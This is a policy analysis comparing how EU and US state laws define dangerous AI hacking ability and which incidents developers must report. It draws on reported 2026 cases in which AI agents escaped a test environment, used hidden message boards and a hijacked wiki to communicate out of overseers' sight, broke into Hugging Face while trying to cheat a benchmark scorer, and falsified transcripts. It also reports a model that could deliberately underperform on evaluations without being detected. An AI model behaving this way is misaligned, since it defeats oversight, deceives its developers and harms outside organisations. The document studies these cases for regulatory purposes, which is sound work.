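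Under the Code, cyber offence includes making large-scale attacks easier for human criminals, so it doesn't matter how closely the hospital attacker supervised the model. The breadth of the EU's definition can also make European findings harder to use elsewhere. If the Commission decided that a model posed an unacceptable systemic risk, California's attorney general couldn't tell from the decision alone whether the danger was mass death or a distorted election. The test results behind the decision would be more useful in California than the decision itself, which would prove little.

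### How companies define dangerous hacking ability

None of these laws specifies how good at hacking a model must be before its developer has to add safeguards. Companies set that level themselves, in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. They began doing so before the laws, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that every member firm names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them can be hard to set and evaluate.

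OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then tighten security around the model and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself.

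OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can use tools to produce, without human help, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework then requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

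Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google then recommends a security level designed to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing the model's weights. Development can continue, but Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before an external release.

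A model could cross Google's threshold without any change in its abilities, because expected harm also depends on the number of attackers and the strength of their targets' defences. When Google decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may also consider competitors' products. If an equally capable but less protected model is already public, the framework treats the risk added by Google's release as likely to be low.

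The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Yet Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS. That ability does not by itself cross any of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic addresses it in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it introduced as its framework for SB 53. That document sorts models into tiers for cyber offence.

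### One law, several working definitions

SB 53 gives some of these documents legal force. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify their claims.

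Suppose two companies have models with the same hacking ability. One has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside experts have tested it. The other has set its top tier higher and promised nothing at this level. If both release their models untested, California's attorney general could sue the first company for breaking its own framework but would have no equivalent case against the second. Companies therefore have a legal reason to promise less, although customers, investors and the press may push them to promise more.

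A foreign authority would have trouble using a California judgment against the first company, because the judgment would establish that the company broke a promise, not that its model was too dangerous under a standard other countries could apply. The authority would need the underlying test results to decide for itself whether the model was too dangerous.

Which document contains the promise also matters. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework for its legal duties and kept the older *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its own approach. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its top cyber tier repeats the older document's Critical definition almost word for word but omits the halt. OpenAI may approve a model for further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.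 Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to the halt would have to rely on the *Preparedness Framework*, which SB 53 doesn't oblige it to follow. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would risk liability if it falsely claimed to have halted, but that would be a different case and probably a harder one to prove.

The documents also use different scales of harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and OpenAI acknowledges there that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems",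 while its compliance documents use SB 53's definition. An official abroad who read that a Californian company had found no catastrophic risk would have to check which definition the company was using.

When a company uses one document to comply with both EU and California law, California might be able to enforce a little more. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU Code requires companies to address and SB 53 doesn't mention. If OpenAI ignored that part, California's attorney general could try to argue that it had broken the framework it published under SB 53. OpenAI would have a good answer, because the framework serves SB 53 only as a plan for catastrophic risks as that law defines them. The part on manipulation is also tentative and contains little that a court could enforce. Anthropic's announcement of its own compliance framework doesn't list manipulation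 among the risks covered, so the attorney general probably couldn't make even this weak argument against Anthropic.

Companies can revise their definitions quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In August OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* just as its models were reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A developer that materially changes its SB 53 framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need approval. After an accident, a foreign investigator would first have to establish which version was in force on the day it happened.

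Developers also write their own tiers under the EU Code, but signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office, and the Commission can question whether a threshold is adequate because the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk. California can penalise a developer for leaving out a required part of its framework, but it has no standard for judging whether a threshold is too high.

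### Why two testers can disagree

Governments could adopt the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it. Most tests of hacking ability give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice server, and count how many it solves. The score depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

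P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it solves at least half of the tasks in a test, and a particular model succeeds 5% of the time. Safeguards also change the score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards. If the hypothetical model refused requests at that rate, its chance of success on each attempt would fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

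| Attempts per task | Safeguards | Expected share of tasks solved | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 5% | No |
| 50 | Off | 92% | Yes |
| 50 | On | 19% | No |

The last figure is probably too low for a real attacker, who could reuse a wording that once got past the safeguards. But none of these testers made a mistake. Fifty attempts without safeguards show what a determined thief could do with stolen weights, so an official who wants to know how well the developer should protect the weights needs the 92% figure. Fifty attempts with safeguards are closer to what a criminal could do through the public service, so an official deciding whether to allow that service may reasonably prefer the 19% figure.

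Test results also depend on the tools and access the tester has. OpenAI measured Astra's ability to write exploits using the access it gives approved security professionals, not the standard product's settings. A foreign institute that could test only the standard product might conclude in good faith that Astra was below the Critical threshold.

Test results can be misleading because of the tasks chosen. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen relevant material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set of tasks from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws.

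A model's test scores may also understate its capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection in adversarial tests, where researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. The company also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. Even so, Astra's ability to underperform undetected makes a low score on a dangerous-capability test weaker evidence of safety.

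Scores are therefore only part of the decision. OpenAI's legal framework uses automated tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but relies on an overall judgment of the evidence to conclude that it has. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An inspector in another country might weigh the same evidence and reach a different conclusion, and a court would find it hard to say that either was wrong.

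Government institutes have begun to compare their testing methods. In 2025 their international network held its third joint testing exercise, with participants from Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the work on cybersecurity. The testers ran AI agents on tasks from public benchmarks, using both open-weight and closed models. They focused on how to run the tests, because methods for testing agents were still immature. Such work could make a British score meaningful in South Korea, but the participants did not set a common pass mark, and no law attached consequences to the results.

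### What the Astra finding required

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did this in two steps, which some coverage treated as one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that it had. By then, experts had watched Astra build an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

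OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

The *Preparedness Framework* called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards. OpenAI describes only partial pauses. After the Hugging Face incident in July, in which other OpenAI models broke into an outside company's systems, it stopped some training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. From 7 August it also paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and on 28 August it restarted a large reinforcement learning run. These pauses are consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards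 before it concluded that Astra was Critical. Only OpenAI could decide whether it had, because it wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and set the standard for the safeguards.

In California, the finding alone triggered no duty, because SB 53 doesn't use OpenAI's categories or treat the discovery of a capability as a reportable incident in itself. If Astra's training used more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had to follow its legal framework and publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks when it released the model. It also had to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

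OpenAI had asked California for stricter rules in August, shortly before the finding. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that such rules would raise costs for smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepted that they might be needed.

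The EU had stronger powers, which the Commission had gained five days before OpenAI's first announcement. If Astra was in the systemic-risk tier, OpenAI had to assess and reduce its cyber risks and, as a signatory of the Code, report on them to the AI Office when it put the model on the European market. The Commission could demand the test results, examine the model and restrict it. It would only have to show that OpenAI had failed in its duties under the AI Act, not that Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical. The Commission's position was weaker in August, when Astra was running only inside the company, because OpenAI's legal framework applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight.

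In Washington, the review was voluntary, so OpenAI did not have to submit Astra. Any designation would have depended on the NSA's benchmark, not OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing, and according to CSIS, it already had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for pre-release testing.

Governments could learn about Astra despite their different definitions. OpenAI published its warning almost four weeks before the release, and officials in London, Seoul or Brussels could read it on the same day as those in Sacramento. They could advise hospitals and power companies to repair their systems faster without deciding whether Astra was a frontier model under any law. But the warning depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish it. A government would have needed legal power over the company to obtain the unpublished test results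 or delay the release.

On 12 June, CSIS reports, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such an order doesn't depend on whether a model has crossed its developer's own threshold.

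## Which events must be reported, and the Hugging Face case

Frontier AI laws also require developers to tell a government when something goes seriously wrong. Without a report, officials may not know there is anything to investigate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether California's law or the EU's required OpenAI to report the break-in.

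### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model kills or injures a person.
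- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first and third kinds require a death or an injury, so a developer doesn't have to report the theft of its model's weights if nobody gets hurt. The second requires a catastrophe that meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Only the fourth kind requires no harm, and it doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

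These conditions leave out some deadly attacks. Suppose the hospital attacker used the model through its ordinary paid service and ten patients died. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody accessed the weights, ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe, the attacker stayed in control of the model, and the model did not deceive its developer.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) cover the same four kinds of event as California's law, in almost identical wording. Illinois also uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the governor of Illinois signed the act on 6 July 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened days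 later, when neither state's law was in force.

California itself uses the term in two ways. In SB 53's whistleblower provisions, it helps determine which employees the law protects. The version of those provisions on FindLaw covers general-purpose models of any size and counts the theft of model weights even if it leads only to property damage. A security engineer could therefore qualify for protection because of a risk that the employer would not have to report even if it came true.

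### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

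One death is enough, so the attack that killed ten patients would qualify. The definition also doesn't require that anyone lost control of the model or that the model deceived its developer.

Two separate duties use this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office "without undue delay". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the Article 73 duty and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details of the Article 55 duty.

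The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, although Article 3(49) does not list them. The Code lists these breaches separately from deaths and other harms, which suggests that signatories must report any such breach. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations, so a developer could argue that a breach counts only if it also leads to one of the Act's four results. A developer that had not signed the Code would have a stronger argument.

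### The deadlines

| Rule | Event | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
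| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after the developer discovers the risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

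The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

New York's wording may contain a loophole. The act gives two starting points for the 72-hour reporting deadline, joined by "or", so a developer might argue that it can take weeks to decide whether an event qualifies and then report within 72 hours of deciding. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the second starting point with no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by having only one starting point.

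The agencies that receive the reports also differ. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. The 24-hour warnings go to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. From 2027, a developer with customers everywhere could have to report a single incident to four governments on three timetables.

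### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The events that led to the break-in began in May, during training at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). AI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software service, and some of the agents reached the internet. One internal team noticed both problems in late May. But the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs wiped the messages, and testing resumed.

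On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public products to measure the models' full ability. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Agents stuck on these tasks set up a new message board and began to look for ways to cheat.

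Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and produced the best figures on the scale of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, and wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

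From 11 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents based on an unreleased research model did most of this. Agents based on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Other agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. None of these accounts mentions an injury.

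OpenAI (2026) added in its first disclosure and later updates that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read data from the other two.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and it connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators.

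The investigators' figures are probably reliable to within an order of magnitude. However, the figures mainly cover the week of 7 to 13 July, and the investigators analysed most of the transcripts with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI was also allowed to remove non-public information from their report, although they say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of the earlier warnings in May comes only from the company.

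### Did California's law require a report?

SB 53 covers unreleased models, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. It is harder for outsiders to establish how much compute was used to train the research model. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but did not give a training compute figure for either. If both used less than 10^26 operations, neither would meet the law's definition, regardless of its other criteria.

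KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California did not require a report because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both reasons make the duty narrower than the law's text does. The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to that kind, and only if the developer designed the test to provoke the deception in question. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can attack an assigned piece of software, not whether it will deceive OpenAI.

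Arnold and Llerena are more cautious in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written in July 2026 for the Institute for Law & AI. They rule out the three kinds of incident that require harm, then test each element of the fourth. They find it "far from clear" whether the incident had to be reported, and conclude that arguably it did not. The evidence published in August changes part of their analysis.

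They doubted whether the models had deceived anyone, because public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of those actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This is good evidence of deception, but the agents' target was the benchmark's scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer only grades work and is not one of its "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that OpenAI's staff and safety monitors would read the same transcripts to supervise the agents.

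Arnold and Llerena thought the test's purpose was arguably no obstacle, for the same reason that KQED's second statement goes too far. The main difficulty they saw was the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and they pointed out that most improvements in a model's capabilities could also make its actions more dangerous. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and escape from the developer's control, and the agents did both on a small scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss of control possible.

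However, the definition's wording favors OpenAI, because the *deception* itself must demonstrate the increased risk, not the incident as a whole. It's easier to argue that hundreds of agents breaking into a company demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe than that small falsifications in a test transcript do. A careful lawyer could still have advised OpenAI either to report or not to, and California's attorney general would have to prove every element to win a penalty for a missing report.

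The deadline would also be open to argument. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, it had until 4 August to report. If it discovered the incident in late May, when a team first saw agents using the message board and the internet, the deadline was in mid-June at the latest, weeks before the attack. The July date is more plausible because the team had not necessarily seen any deception in May.

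Arnold and Llerena object to this kind of definition because a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or has become more dangerous, until someone has investigated, and an early report is supposed to start that investigation. They want states to require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt. The main argument for the narrow definition is political. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and signed this one only after legislators softened it under pressure from industry. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong but the work unfinished. A broader duty would also mean more reports for companies, though the current ones require so little information that the extra work should be small.

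### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but that does not show it had to, since a company may report a doubtful case as a precaution. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The incident easily fits the Code's wording because it was a cyberattack that compromised dozens of servers. The five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July if OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July. The case under Article 3(49) alone is weaker because nobody was hurt and Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so any disruption was reversible. The remaining grounds are serious harm to property, for which OpenAI's accounts include no estimate, and a breach of fundamental-rights rules, which might apply if the private data included personal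 information.

Analysts also disagree about whether the AI Act applied at all. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the German think tank cep, concludes that the event probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI had not released the main model and was testing it internally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), takes the opposite view of this case but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

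The simplest answer to Küsters is that the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was a released product, available in Europe. DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same month as the attack, so the argument works only if the model was on the European market when its agents copied the data. Those agents also played a much smaller part in the attack than the research model did. But the Code requires a report if a model's involvement led to a breach even indirectly, and it sets no minimum for how much the model must have contributed.

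The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest another answer, because they treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, both before and after release. If OpenAI built the research model from the same initial training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, the two might count as one model already on the market. OpenAI has said only that they were comparable in scale.

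Two other arguments against the exemption are weaker. The first is that the Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital of the Act refers to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. A voluntary code and a recital can help a court interpret Article 2(8), but they cannot override it. The second is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents inside a laboratory.

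| Question | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover an unreleased model? | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Disputed |
| Does it exempt testing? | Only a test designed to provoke the deception | Testing before release |
| Is a break-in without injury enough? | Only if the model also deceived its developer and showed higher catastrophic risk | Yes under the Code; under the Act alone, only if a listed harm follows |
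| Did OpenAI have to report this one? | Unclear | Probably |

The two laws have nearly opposite gaps, so an incident that involved only an unreleased model and injured nobody might not have to be reported under either, even if the model broke into dozens of companies.

Küsters objects that this gap will persist because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He notes that independent investigators in aviation cover accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. He proposes that the Commission clarify, through the Code or new guidance, how developers should report serious incidents from pre-release testing. Using the Code would be quicker than amending the Act, but it would bind only the companies that sign it.

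### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two other incidents became public in September 2026. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developer did not intend.

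OpenAI then filed an incident report with the Commission, according to the technology news site TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. TNW relied on a Reuters report in which Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not give its date. The date matters because Reuters had also found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before the company said anything publicly. If OpenAI reported to the Commission only after the researchers had published, it would be hard to argue that it reported without undue delay.

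But it's also unclear whether taking over the wiki was a serious incident. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The five-day deadline would apply only if taking over an abandoned website counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the fifteen-day deadline only if it seriously harmed the owner's property. The takeover plainly doesn't fit California's first three kinds of incident. It might fit the fourth if the agents used the wiki to get around OpenAI's controls, but the state would still have to prove deception and increased catastrophic risk.

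News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that it did not. TNW's claim that it did is more convincing because TNW names the official who confirmed the filing. Both outlets cite the same Commission warning that such reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one may have misunderstood the spokesperson. The Commission has not published the report, so readers can't check which account is right.

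Euractiv's article was mainly about a third incident, at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

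OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only its worst incidents, as Euractiv infers, but OpenAI's account of RubyGems, if true, describes no serious incident under any of the definitions. Even the researchers' account describes only an attempt, and the Code's deadlines apply only to breaches that have happened. The Code treats near misses as background information to include in a report on a related serious incident. A near miss can also require a signatory to update a model's existing safety report, but only if it materially undermines the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

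Outsiders discovered the activity at the wiki and RubyGems. The deadlines in the Code and the state laws start only when the developer learns of the problem, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. A foreign regulator that relied on these reports would learn of problems at such a company later than at companies with better monitoring.

### When one authority knows and another does not

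Early reporting might have helped most in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials who knew that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet and exchanging messages could have warned other companies and asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. But because the agents had not yet harmed anyone, the known facts did not clearly meet any of the definitions, so the internal team's observations stayed within OpenAI.

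For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, law enforcement had the company's complaint but did not know who the attacker was, while OpenAI held the logs that could identify the attacker. A better definition could not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI had not yet made the connection. OpenAI announced it publicly within a day of doing so, faster than any statutory deadline required except the 24-hour one for imminent danger. OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to a statement to Bloomberg that KQED cites. The mismatch did less damage than it could have, largely because OpenAI chose to disclose.

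A company has to report an event only to the authorities whose definitions cover it. Suppose an unreleased model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations escapes its developer's control in March 2027 and injures a worker at a factory in Spain. The developer must report this to California, New York and Illinois, but it can argue that the EU's exemption for testing applies. Suppose that in April, a released model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations breaks into a hospital chain in Texas without hurting anyone. If its developer has signed the Code, it must report to the AI Office within five days, but it doesn't have to report to the three states because the model is too small. In both cases, the authorities nearest to the victim might first learn of the model's role from the press.

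The authorities that receive a report may not be free to pass it on. California and Illinois let their officials send incident reports to the federal government and to the state's own governor, legislature and agencies, but their laws do not mention foreign authorities. New York's office may also send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which could include a foreign regulator. In the EU, Arnold and Llerena note, Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with it. From 2027, New York may therefore have a clearer legal route than California for exchanging reports with the Commission, even though most of the leading developers are Californian.

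Reports on the same event would also be difficult to compare. California's form requires only a date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Signatories of the EU Code must also describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and their response. They must add a root cause analysis as soon as they can, update the report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final version within 60 days after that. An American official could not tell from California's short statement whether a similar case in the EU file had the same cause.

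Public databases don't solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news reports of AI incidents. Its definition of an incident resembles the EU's but does not require the harm to be serious. The monitor has at least three entries that cover the Hugging Face attack:

- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the attack as a disruption and reports that the agents stole no customer data.
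- The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) counts four other platforms as victims, although OpenAI described the misuse of single accounts there, not a breach of the platforms themselves.
- The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* combines the attack with incidents at Meta and Anthropic, classifies it as harm to property and mentions an investigation by Alabama.

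A researcher counting entries would find three incidents where OpenAI reported one, and could count anywhere from one to five victims. Official statistics will be compiled more carefully but will be less detailed. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report that anonymises and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a European official could not tell from the yearly report whether it included the Hugging Face attack.

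## Investigating and fining a developer based abroad

A regulator that learns of an incident abroad still has to show that its law binds the developer, get answers from the company and other authorities, set a penalty and collect it. The most advanced example is the European Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents from the two Californian companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. By early December both companies had answered questions from the Commission, but it had not opened formal proceedings.

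### Binding a company outside the EU

The AI Act reaches a foreign developer once it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Examples in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines include access through a programming interface, a download from a public repository and an app built on the model. OpenAI met this condition by selling access to its models in Europe, and would have met it without an office there.

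A developer can stay outside the Act by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product anyway and sells it there, the guidelines treat the seller as the model's provider. The Commission could then pursue the seller, but the seller would probably never have seen the training records.

The question can also arise for a single model, because a company may sell one model in Europe and hold back another. In September, the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Availability could matter a great deal in a case about a model that its developer had shown only to selected customers.

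Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and hands it to the AI Office on request. The Commission can write to the representative instead of the provider. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

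The Commission can therefore contact a representative in Europe who keeps the developer's documents, but it can't fine the representative, because the fines for general-purpose models fall on providers. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. His firm sells this service, but the Act's text supports him.

### Asking the developer

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The office may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores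 a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access.

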